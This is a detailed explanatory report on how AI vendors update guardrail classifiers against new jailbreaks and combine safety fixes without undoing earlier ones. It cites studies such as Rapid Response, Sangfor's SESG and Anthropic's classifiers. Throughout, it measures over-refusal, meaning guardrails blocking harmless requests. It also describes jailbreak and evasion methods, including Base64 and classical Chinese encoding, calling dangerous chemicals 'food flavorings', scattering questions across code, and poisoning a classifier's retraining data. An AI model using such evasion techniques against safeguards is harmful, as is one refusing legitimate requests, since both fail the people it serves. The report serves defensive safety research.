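Because a guardrail is separate from the main model, a bad update may block legitimate requests, but it can't make the main model less fluent or worse at maths. The guardrail is also much smaller, so vendors can update it far more often. Retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that its safety training is often months behind the newest jailbreaks, as Piet, Chow and colleagues point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025).

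Guardrail models also need to be updated as jailbreaks change. Piet and colleagues collected jailbreaks and harmless requests from ten months of 2023 and trained a detector on the first month's data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A new way of disguising requests can reduce detection more sharply, and immediately. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) sent 100 harmful requests to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, which flagged 72 of them. When they encoded the same requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, it flagged only 12.

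The fault stays in the main model, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the guardrail. A guardrail can block a biased answer but can't replace it with a fair one. It also has to be running properly. While testing Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

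### From one jailbreak to a thousand

The idea of answering new jailbreaks with quick guardrail updates comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024). Attackers had broken some highly rated defences within hours of their release, so Peng and colleagues proposed that vendors watch for new jailbreaks and use a few examples of each kind to block the whole class.

One example of a jailbreak is too little to train on, so a language model first summarises the jailbreak's strategy and then writes similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy with Llama-3.1-70B and used the results in five defences.

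The RapidResponseBench benchmark has six jailbreak strategies and a variant of each that the defence hasn't been given. For example, the defence might be given harmful requests written in a simple letter-shifting cipher and then tested on requests in Morse code. The protected models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the guardrail was the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2.

| Defence | What it does with the examples | Result |
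|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the guardrail with a LoRA adapter | Best on both the same strategies and the variants |
| Regex | Has a language model write text patterns to block | Strong on the same strategies, much weaker on variants |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on vectors that represent whole prompts | Much weaker on variants |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the guardrail the five most similar known jailbreaks | Loses less on variants than regex or embedding |
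| Defence prompt | Adds a written reminder after the user's prompt | Sometimes better on variants than on the same strategies |

Given one example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the variants. Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. The retrained guardrail let through 12% of attacks across both test sets without them and about 1.3% with all of them. Without generated examples, the defence prompt did better than the retrained guardrail, but adding them hardly helped the prompt.

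All five defences increased refusals of harmless requests. Guard fine-tuning increased them least, partly because Peng and colleagues adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. But they took the harmless requests for both training and testing from a version of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, that excludes inappropriate content, so few would resemble a jailbreak. The result is therefore weak evidence of how guard fine-tuning would treat the closely related harmless prompts that activation steering handled so poorly.

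The generated data could make this problem worse. When asked to write a jailbreak about bombs, Llama once produced a request for a device to warn a community in an emergency. The training sets contain about 1,000 generated prompts per strategy, which suggests that nobody removed such mistakes. If so, the guardrail would have learned to block these requests.

Peng and colleagues also say this approach is enough only if each failure does little harm, so that the vendor has time to fix the guardrail before serious damage builds up. That condition plausibly holds for a scam that requires many conversations, but it fails if a single answer could help someone cause a catastrophe.

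Anthropic nevertheless uses the approach as one layer of protection against catastrophic misuse. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes generating synthetic jailbreaks like those the company discovers and training a new classifier on them. However, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers could exploit retraining to slip poisoned examples into a classifier's training data.

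### One round of updates at Sangfor

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has updated its commercial guardrail in a similar way since April 2026. Ming and colleagues, several of whom work there, described the system, Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), in August 2026. The guardrail has 1.7 billion parameters, and their paper covers six updates, from v0, deployed on 30 March 2026, to v6.

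A round starts when Sangfor's security team confirms a failure and describes it, with at least 30 examples. Reports come from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and online forums. To find harmful topics that nobody has reported, software turns each conversation *x* into a vector and measures its average distance from the ten most similar training examples:

*s*(*x*) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(*x*, *x*ᵢ)]

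The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, so familiar conversations score close to 0. The software keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples, groups similar ones, and passes groups of at least 30 to the team.

Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. For a new disguise, they work out its rewriting rules and apply them to both harmful and harmless plain requests, so the guardrail can't just learn to block everything in classical Chinese. For a new harmful topic, the harmless examples cover the same subject. For instance, one harmful example tells people with a gas leak to switch on an extractor fan, which could ignite the gas, while its harmless counterpart tells them to open the windows and leave.

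Another stage checks each label against the security team's boundary between harmful and harmless, and sends bad examples back for rewriting. This check should catch mistakes like the one involving the emergency warning device.

Next, the system selects examples based on how well the current guardrail classifies them. The guardrail classifies each example eight times, with some randomness. An example counts as hard if any verdict is wrong or if average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The system keeps every hard example and adds some easy ones. The ratio of easy to hard examples is higher for the type, harmful or harmless, that the guardrail already handles better. For example, if there are 1,000 hard harmful examples and 400 hard harmless ones, the system keeps all 1,400, then adds 250 easy harmful examples (a quarter of 1,000) and 200 easy harmless ones (half of 400).

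The easy examples stop the new guardrail from overcorrecting. On gambling requests, training on this selection of 2,740 examples gave an F1 score of 98.6, compared with 97.3 for all 4,000 and 90.1 for the hard ones alone. Ming and colleagues report a similar drop for role-play jailbreaks without the easy examples, from 98.4 to 89.4, but 89.4 is the same figure they give for the share of harmful prompts caught. The published detection and false alarm rates imply an F1 of about 93.6, so the loss was closer to 5 points than 9.

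Finally, the system trains a new guardrail from the original Qwen3 model on the data kept from every round so far. Restarting from the original model keeps a bad update from carrying over into the next guardrail, and training on the old data helps prevent forgetting. This is practical because the guardrail is small, so training takes about six hours on eight graphics processors.

### The rule for releasing an update

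The F1 scores of the new guardrail decide what happens next:

| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Below 90 on the new threat | Generate new training data |
| At least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Deploy |
| Anything else | Corrective training, then another test |

The first update was for jailbreaks in classical Chinese. After ordinary training, the guardrail scored 92.65 on them. That was too low to deploy but high enough that training didn't need to start again, so the system moved on to corrective training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The guardrail classified each example several times and received rewards for correct labels, with larger penalties for missing a harmful request than for blocking a harmless one. Its score rose to 96.65, and the system deployed it as v1. Only one of the other five rounds needed this step. If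 the guardrail still fails on a threat after a second attempt, the security team takes over.

The rule has two gaps. The first is that a guardrail can reach an F1 score of 95 despite many false alarms, especially when most prompts in the test set are harmful. The role-play set has 1,260 harmful prompts and 643 harmless ones, so a guardrail that caught every harmful prompt but wrongly blocked 132 harmless ones, about a fifth, would still score 95. Sangfor's guardrail did much better, wrongly blocking 1.7% of the harmless role-play prompts and 1.5% of the harmless gambling ones, but the rule doesn't require this. A separate limit on false alarms would close this gap.

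The rule also checks only the new threat and earlier ones, not general performance. Version v4 passed even though its score on one general benchmark had fallen by 4 points.

### Scores before and after

The table shows F1 scores for the six threats, along with those of AdaptiveGuard, the adaptive guardrail by Yang and colleagues:

| Threat | v0 | Version that added the fix | v6 | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
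| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 (v1) | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 (v2) | 99.1 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 (v3) | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 (v4) | 98.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 (v5) | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 (v6) | 97.0 | 92.5 |

No fix lost more than 0.6 points by v6. General performance also held up overall, although some versions in between did worse:

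| General benchmark | v0 | Lowest from v1 to v6 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.3 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 86.6 |
| XSTest | 79.7 | 80.9 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 77.0 | 73.8 | 76.8 |
| CHiSafetyBench | 88.5 | 88.5 | 91.6 |
| S-Eval | 93.7 | 91.1 | 94.7 |

Ming and colleagues repeated the six updates on three other models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and got similar results, so the method doesn't depend on one particular model.

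The evidence still comes mostly from Sangfor's own product, since the company's traffic supplied most of the test prompts and its staff decided which ones were harmful. To check the results on outside material, Ming and colleagues reproduced three published jailbreak methods. The guardrail's scores on these rose from 71–82 to 92–97. But these test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a guardrail that blocked everything would score 100. The researchers have released all nine test sets, so other groups can check the scores.

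Comparisons with other companies' guardrails need care because the harm categories follow the content rules of the country where Sangfor's product operates. One test prompt, for example, is considered harmful because it calls Chongqing a South Korean city. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.9 on this threat. It probably wasn't built to treat such claims as unsafe, so the score reflects a difference in policy more than poor detection.

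SESG also handles only single requests and single exchanges. It was not trained or tested on harmful requests that a user spreads over several messages.

### Harms that look like ordinary text

AdaptiveGuard doesn't wait for people to confirm a failure. It updates itself whenever a prompt looks unusual. Yang and colleagues built it from GPT-2, a model with 137 million parameters, in collaboration with the toll road operator Transurban. For each prompt, the software takes a vector *f* of the guardrail's own activations and measures its distance from the average safe training prompt and the average unsafe one:

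*d* = √[(*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)]

Here μ is the average, and Σ describes how much the activations normally vary in each direction. A deviation of 2 counts as a distance of 1 in a direction where activations typically vary by 2, but as 4 where they vary by 0.5. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the software trains a LoRA adapter on the prompt.

Yang and colleagues tested this on ten kinds of jailbreak, including ciphers and translation into Zulu. The software flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unusual. The guardrail reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard, and its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85. Full fine-tuning stopped the jailbreaks as well as the small adapter did, but it lowered the score on ordinary prompts to 80.

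However, every prompt in these updates was a jailbreak, and the ordinary prompts were short, plain requests, so a guardrail that learned to block anything strange would have done just as well. Testing the updated guardrail on harmless text in Base64 or Zulu would show whether it had learned to recognise harm or only unfamiliar formats.

Ming and colleagues found the opposite problem when they ran AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's threats. Two of the threats, advice to switch on a fan during a gas leak and a false claim about a city, are phrased as ordinary sentences. The detector never fired on them, so the guardrail learned nothing from them. For the other four threats, Ming and colleagues gave AdaptiveGuard their full set of training examples, and it still scored lower than SESG. The exact gaps deserve some caution because this was their own comparison, but the two misses follow directly from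 AdaptiveGuard's design. A guardrail that looks for unusual text can't detect harm in ordinary text, which is why SESG also relies on customer reports and on comparing meanings.

### How fast is a fix?

The three projects measure speed in different units. Peng and colleagues count the jailbreak examples a defence needs, Yang and colleagues count training steps, and Ming and colleagues count hours. Two of AdaptiveGuard's training steps take just over a second, but that figure leaves out the time spent collecting and checking the examples, so it can't be compared directly with SESG's.

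A typical SESG round takes 16 hours: 2 for people to confirm and describe the failure, 5 to generate examples, 3 to check and select them, and 6 to train. Corrective training adds about 8 hours. The same work took Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours by hand. Ming and colleagues say the new process takes roughly a fifth of the time. That fits a 16-hour round compared with 90 hours by hand, but a round with corrective training would take three fifths as long as 40 hours of manual work.

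From April to June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats without the security team having to take over. It closed about seven a month, compared with the team's previous maximum of three or four. The exception was a jailbreak in a language with little training data. Both of SESG's attempts to fix it failed because the models that generate its examples are weak in such languages.

Users are exposed from the first successful attack until the fix is running. SESG's 16 to 24 hours cover only part of that period, because they start when the security team begins to confirm a failure and exclude the final release review. If a jailbreak circulates for three weeks before anyone reports it, cutting the repair from 90 hours to 16 shortens the exposure by only about an eighth. In that case, better monitoring might reduce exposure more than faster training.

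### Retraining without new labels

Piet and colleagues updated a guardrail model with almost no human involvement. They trained a 3-billion-parameter jailbreak detector on one month of labelled data, then had it label each new week's prompts and retrained it on those labels. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless requests, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as retraining on correct labels.

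Self-labelling works only if jailbreaks change slowly enough for the old detector to recognise most of the new ones. The data made this easier, because about three quarters of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates that the researchers combined with different harmful requests. Self-labelling missed more jailbreaks when it started with only one week of labelled data. The detector also caught only 10% to 14% of successful attacks made with two automated methods that were not in its training data.

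To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests suspicious prompts. It removes the harmful request from a prompt, inserts ten others in turn, and sends each version to a model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the prompt is probably a reusable jailbreak. The system caught 51% and 79% of the successful automated attacks. It also raised false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, so the researchers suggest using it to alert analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

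Newer systems also differ in how much human work they need. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guardrail that searches for new research on jailbreaks every week or month and updates its stored knowledge by itself. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guardrail continuously against a program that invents attacks. The guardrail catches an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, though that figure doesn't account for false alarms.

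*Persona Guardrail* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, refining a readable list of the intentions users may have instead of retraining the classifier. A program can propose changes to the list, and tests on separate examples determine whether they are good enough, but the program can't approve or deploy its own proposals. Reviewers can also question a readable rule more easily than a change in weights.

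### When the design has to change

More training data won't help if the guardrail's input leaves out the evidence it needs. An earlier version of Anthropic's system had one classifier that checked requests and another that checked answers alone. Testers got past them by asking the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answers look harmless without the request. They also scattered a harmful question across pieces of code. Cunningham and colleagues responded by using a single classifier to check the answer together with the request.

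A later version added a first check that takes little compute and passes only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. In the newest version, the first check is a probe, a simple classifier that runs on the main model's activations. People tried to get past each version with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To count as serious, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

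| Version | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last three versions together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the first. The differences among those three are too small to rank them. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 serious jailbreaks, so finding only one in that many is weak evidence of further improvement. The reduction in computation is much clearer. Outside testers also contribute to such changes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government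 testers found blind spots that led to targeted improvements in its filters.

A separate guardrail is easy to update because it is independent of the main model. A probe is less independent because it reads the main model's activations, which any change to that model can alter. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the main models. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a test of ranking alone would have missed the problem. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to about 1% without new labels.

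## Adding a second fix without undoing the first

Sangfor's guardrail kept its earlier fixes because the company retrains it from the original model on every past threat. Developers usually patch a main model one failure at a time, using only data about that failure. A vendor that has fixed toxicity and then finds a gender bias has to combine the two fixes, and in most tests so far the second fix has weakened the first.

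### Why fixes interfere

Two fixes interfere when they share parameters. A policy patch for Llama-2-7B stores everything it has learned in 204,800 numbers. If a patch trained to reduce toxicity is then trained on bias examples, each step changes those numbers to reduce the bias loss, which doesn't rise when the model becomes toxic again. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes the same process in a model's own weights, where later training can disturb parameters that safe behaviour depends on. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that most research on forgetting has tried to preserve skills, not alignment.

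Fixes with separate parameters can still interfere with each other, because they change the same activations. In the earlier two-number example, the refusal vector moves a jailbreak to (5, 2), and the model refuses because the first number is above 4. Suppose the vendor later adds a second vector, (−2, 0), to reduce over-refusal. The jailbreak is now at (3, 2) and the model complies again, although the first vector is still in place.

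Arif and colleagues measure forgetting by testing for the first failure twice. For a score *m* where lower is better, such as the toxic rate,

*F* = *m*(after all later training) − *m*(immediately after the fix)

A positive *F* means part of the fix has been lost. The score depends on how well the fix originally worked, since a patch that barely worked has little effect to lose.

### Three ways to combine policy patches

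Arif and colleagues tried three ways of combining patches on Llama-2-7B. Averaging, the simplest, takes the mean of separately trained patches, number by number. Stacking keeps the patches separate and uses them together. The paper describes stacking in one place as combining independently trained patches when the model runs, and in another as freezing the earlier patches while training the next. Sequential training trains a single patch on each risk in turn.

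They tested two risks (toxicity, then gender bias) and afterwards added a third, harmful requests:

| Method | Toxic rate, two risks | Toxic rate, three risks | Sentences with a gendered word, three risks | Safe answers to harmful requests, three risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 100% | 66% | 10% |
| Sequential | 58% | 85% | 18% | 94% |
| Stacked | 83% | 93% | 22% | 100% |
| Averaged | 100% | 99% | 56% | 8% |

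With the toxicity patch alone, the model had a toxic rate of 43%. After sequential training on all three risks, the rate was 85%, so the forgetting score is 0.85 − 0.43 = 0.42. The patch had lowered the toxic rate by 57 points, and later training undid almost three quarters of that. When the model was trained on only two risks, the score was 0.15.

The 43% comes from a different test setup than the lower rates reported for single toxicity patches. Subtracting one of those lower rates from 85% would therefore reflect both forgetting and differences between the tests.

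The toxic rate is also a strict measure, because one toxic answer out of 25 is enough to count a prompt as toxic. If every answer had the same independent chance of being toxic, a rate of 43% would mean that about 2% of answers were toxic, and 85% would mean about 7%. These figures are rough because real prompts vary. But the average score of the most toxic answer to each prompt was 0.84 without a patch and still 0.71 after sequential training, which means that little of the improvement in the worst answers remained.

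The most recent fix did best. The model answered 94% of harmful requests safely after sequential training and 100% after stacking, but toxicity, the first risk patched, returned almost completely. Vendors can't save the most important fix for last, because users and attackers determine the order in which failures come to light. The bias results are harder to interpret because two different bias scores have identical values in both the sequential row (0.18) and the stacked row (0.22), which may be a copying error.

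Averaging removed nearly all the benefit. A likely reason is that a patch's vectors work together as one input. If the first vector is (4, 0) in one patch and (0, 4) in the other, their average is (2, 2), which neither training run tested. Arif and colleagues stress that the averaged patch did worse than no patch on harmful requests, at 8% compared with 10%. The result shows that averaging didn't help, but with 77 test prompts the difference is about two answers, which is too small to show that it did harm.

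### Does joining patches end to end work?

These results conflict with the paper's first version, in which Arif and colleagues concluded that "simple concatenation composes specialists into a multi-risk patch". Concatenation means placing one patch after the other in front of the request, with a neutral separator between them. The revised paper still lists concatenation as an advantage of policy patches, although they concluded from its three-risk experiment that current methods can't add new fixes while preserving all the old ones.

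The evidence for concatenation came from an earlier test on Llama-2-7B:

| Patch in front of the request | Toxic rate | Sentences with a gendered word | Gender logits difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 34.0% | 0.70 |
| Toxicity | 0% | 30.4% | 0.36 |
| Bias | 0% | 0.8% | 0.49 |
| Toxicity, then bias | 0% | 5.6% | 0.48 |
| Bias, then toxicity | 0% | 28.0% | 0.66 |
| One patch trained on both | 1.6% | 12.4% | 0.25 |

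The 0% toxicity scores can't show whether the toxicity patch still has any effect once the bias patch is added, because the bias patch also scores 0% by itself. How well the bias fix survived depended on the order of the patches. When the bias patch was next to the request, 5.6% of sentences contained a gendered word, compared with 28.0% when the toxicity patch came between them, which is almost as many as with the toxicity patch alone.

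The bias patch probably didn't fix toxicity either. In the revised paper, the patched model's toxic rate is again 0%, but its text scores 0.575 on a measure of repeated three-word sequences, while Llama-2's scores in the main toxicity tests were at most 0.11. A model that has largely stopped responding to the prompt and just repeats harmless phrases can get the same toxicity score as one that responds politely, so a test of combined patches also has to measure repetition. The stock answers from the patched Vicuna-7B may be a milder form of the same problem.

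### Replaying old examples

Replay means mixing training examples from earlier fixes into the data for a new one. When Arif and colleagues trained one patch on toxicity and then bias, they drew half of the examples in the imitation stage and a quarter in the DPO stage from earlier data. The toxic rate was 58% with or without replay. Only bias and fluency improved.

Replay had a much larger effect on LoRA adapters. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three ordinary tasks (writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions), one after another, in all six possible orders. Without replay, the average attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. The order made a large difference. Science questions raised Llama's rate to only 10.4% when they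 came first, but when they came last, the final rate averaged 47.7%.

They then added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. The examples can enter the loss in two ways:

*L* = task loss + β · (imitation loss on the stored answers) + α · (squared difference from the original model's token scores)

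The β term teaches the model to give the stored answers. The α term, called distillation, keeps the model's score for every possible next token close to what it was before the new training. Setting either constant to zero switches that term off. The table gives averages over three task orders, with over-refusal measured on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones:

| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal |
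|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Stored answers prevented forgetting on Mistral and made the model far safer than it had been originally, but it also refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Distillation kept both models close to their starting points, so Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones.

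Distillation therefore seems better suited to protecting an earlier patch, provided the stored scores come from the patched model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used scores from the original model because they had no earlier patch to protect. The scores take up considerable space, since each token of a stored answer needs one score for every token in the vocabulary. With Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 500 answers of 200 tokens each need 3.2 billion scores, or 6.4 gigabytes at two bytes per score.

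Changing the mix of examples also helps. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used both terms and raised the share of harmless examples from 30% to 50% in two task orders on Mistral. Over-refusal fell by 11 points in one order and 15 in the other, while the attack success rate rose by 6 points and 1 point, respectively.

None of these drawbacks appeared in the task scores. Mistral's code scores, for example, ranged only from 53.2 to 54.1 across all the methods. Comparing refusal directions before and after training wasn't a reliable test either. On Mistral, the direction stayed much closer to the original with distillation (a similarity of 0.98) than with stored answers (0.72), yet the model with stored answers complied with far fewer harmful requests.

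It is unclear why replay worked here but did so little for toxicity in a policy patch. Capacity may be one reason, since each of these LoRA adapters has about 14 million parameters, roughly 70 times as many as a policy patch, and every new task gets its own adapter. The experiments also measured different failures, and refusal may be easier to maintain than non-toxic writing, which has no standard answer to repeat.

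Replay requires old examples, which a vendor may not have if someone else trained the model, but the model itself can generate some. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes combining part of the original training data of Nemotron 3 Super, the open model on which Jupiter-N is based, with new examples generated by the unmodified model. The developers could target the generated examples at particular abilities they wanted to preserve. A vendor could do the same with a patched model's refusals, although the examples would also reproduce any over-refusal.

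### Keeping fixes in separate adapters

A vendor can also train a separate LoRA adapter for each purpose and merge them. How well this works depends partly on how the vendor merges them. An adapter changes the weights by the product of two thin matrices, *AB*. Adding two finished products gives *A*₁*B*₁ + *A*₂*B*₂, which is what each adapter learned. Adding the thin matrices first gives

(*A*₁ + *A*₂)(*B*₁ + *B*₂) = *A*₁*B*₁ + *A*₂*B*₂ + *A*₁*B*₂ + *A*₂*B*₁

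and the last two terms are changes that nobody trained.

Even without these terms, the adapters can push the same weights in conflicting directions. *LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) reduces this conflict by filling each *A* with fixed random numbers and training only *B*. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the adapters overlap very little.

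They merged four adapters for Llama-3-8B, trained on language understanding, maths, code and safety. With the safety adapter alone, the model refused 92.8% of harmful requests. After merging, it refused between 74.1% and 84.4% with ordinary LoRA adapters, depending on the merging method, and 86.6% with the nearly perpendicular ones. The difference was larger for code. With the same merging method, the model solved 62.2% of programming problems within ten attempts using the nearly perpendicular adapters and 22.3% using ordinary ones.

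The safety adapter still lost 6 points. Merging by weighted average usually weakens each adapter, which may explain some of that loss. Zhang, You and colleagues considered the merged result too weak where safety matters most, so they tried training the adapters sequentially, starting with safety. They let only the most important 10% of the entries in each adapter's *B* change. Two such selections share about 1% of all entries, so later training leaves most of the safety changes intact. This version preserved refusals best, whereas ordinary LoRA lost many of them, especially after training on about 170,000 language examples. The restriction also limits how much each adapter can learn, and the version without it generally did better on the new tasks. Neither experiment measured over-refusal, and each included only one safety fix.

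Keeping adapters perpendicular doesn't guarantee that their effects will combine. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) presents a method that makes adapters exactly perpendicular, which removes direct interference, but this didn't reliably combine their behaviours. Later layers process the sum of the changes, and two changes that don't overlap in the weights can still push the model toward different answers to the same request.

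Another option is to activate only the adapters relevant to a request. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes software that picks the 20 most relevant adapters for each input and gives unrelated ones almost no weight. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed stable, which suggests that interference was limited. For safety patches, however, the selection step is a new weak point, because a jailbreak disguised as a maths problem might activate the maths adapter and leave out the safety one.

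### Steering in two directions at once

Steering vectors add up in the same way, so their overlap can be calculated directly. If two vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of *c*, adding both moves the activation 1 + *c* along the first vector's direction. The first vector therefore has its full effect at that layer when *c* is 0 and loses half of it when *c* is −0.5.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, found that pairs of vectors worked together in four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters when the vectors were nearly perpendicular and each was added at the layer that suited it best. Combinations became less reliable as the vectors overlapped more.

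Removing the overlap afterwards helps less than this suggests. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) combined vectors for writing styles, such as formal tone or rhetorical questions, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Using two vectors at once lowered the strength of each style by an average of 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and method. With perpendicular vectors, the average drop was still 29 points on Qwen and 16 on Llama, and much of the text became incoherent. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the intended styles. Styles may be harder to combine than safety fixes because they all affect the wording of every sentence, but a vendor with four steering patches should expect to retune their strengths each time it adds another.

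Applying each vector only where it is needed seems to matter more than keeping vectors perpendicular. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) presents a method that trains a switch for each vector:

*h*′ = *h* + Σ *G*ₜ(*h*)*v*ₜ

*G*ₜ ranges from 0 to 1 and should be near 0 when the activation doesn't show fault *t*. On toxic text, the switch for the toxicity vector averaged 0.61 and the others 0.14. The table compares this method with two ways of combining LoRA adapters on Llama-3.1-8B. The scores are accuracy on multiple-choice tests, so they don't show how the model writes:

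| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| Separate adapters, merged | 53.3% | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| Separate adapters, one selected per input | 55.1% | 55.0% | 56.8% |
| Vectors with switches, trained together | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

Dropping the requirement that vectors be nearly perpendicular lowered the truthfulness score by 2.3 points, and dropping the penalty for steering text that was already good lowered it by 4.6 points. However, the vectors and switches are trained together, so correcting a fourth fault would probably mean retraining them all.

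A steering vector designed for a purpose unrelated to safety can also undo a safety fix. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) traced this damage to a part of the vector that weakens refusal but contributes little to its intended effect. Li and Kasneci removed that part while limiting any loss of the intended effect and any increase in over-refusal. With the corrected vectors, models complied with harmful requests much less often, including under attacks that hadn't been used to make the correction. A vendor could correct a new patch in the same way before combining it with an existing one.

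### Starting again with all the old cases

The most dependable way to preserve old fixes is to train a new patch from the base model on all past failures together, as Sangfor does with its guardrail. Arif and colleagues also trained one 100-vector patch on toxicity and bias together. It had a toxic rate of 1.6% and the smallest gender logits difference of any patch in their concatenation table. But gendered words appeared in 12.4% of sentences, compared with 0.8% for the bias patch, so training on both risks together can also weaken one of the fixes.

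They didn't train a joint patch for all three risks, which would have been the most useful comparison with the 85% toxic rate from sequential training. A joint patch might have taken only about five GPU-hours to train, since one toxicity patch takes 1.7.

Training time grows with every fix, because each new patch repeats the training for all the earlier ones. If each failure adds 1.7 GPU-hours, the tenth patch takes 17 GPU-hours and all ten take about 94 in total, compared with 17 for ten separate patches. The 94 GPU-hours are still slightly less than the 96 it took to train the detoxified Llama-2 once.

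## Whether fixes hold against attackers and later changes to the model

Retraining a patch on all past failures helps keep the vendor's later fixes from undoing it, but doesn't protect it from people outside the company. Attackers look for prompts that get around the patch. Customers fine-tune the patched model, compress it or merge it with other models, usually without meaning any harm. The vendor can also replace the model with a new version in which the old failure returns.

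### Attackers who adapt

Arif and colleagues tested their patches for harmful requests on Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B against three jailbreak methods: an automated attacker that revises its prompts, a simplified suffix attack (which adds text to the end of a request) and a set of ready-made jailbreak prompts. Without the patch, every method succeeded on all 100 harmful requests, even when the model had a written safety instruction. With the patch, none succeeded.

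These attacks were weak. The automated attacker had only five queries per request, which was enough against models that answered about 70% of harmful requests without a jailbreak. Real attackers can try many more times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, five attempts would succeed about 5% of the time and 500 attempts more than 99% of the time. The ready-made prompts were older than the patch, so nobody had written them to defeat it. Like the earlier test of these patches, these tests did not measure over-refusal. Arif and colleagues describe stronger adaptive attacks as an open question.

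An adaptive attacker studies a defence and designs the attack around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes such attacks on 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero. The paper doesn't cover policy patches, because it came out a month before the first version of the policy patch paper. But Xiong and colleagues' defence prompts, which like policy patches add something to the input, were much weaker against adapted jailbreaks.

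Weight patches can also leave a model open to attack. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), one jailbreak technique succeeded on 47.4% of harmful prompts with the original Llama-3.1-8B and on 78.4% after fine-tuning. A weight patch lowered the rate to 63.0%, recovering only about half of the lost resistance. Han and Takahashi do not claim that their Safety Direction Adapter resists attackers who adapt to it or who have the model's weights.

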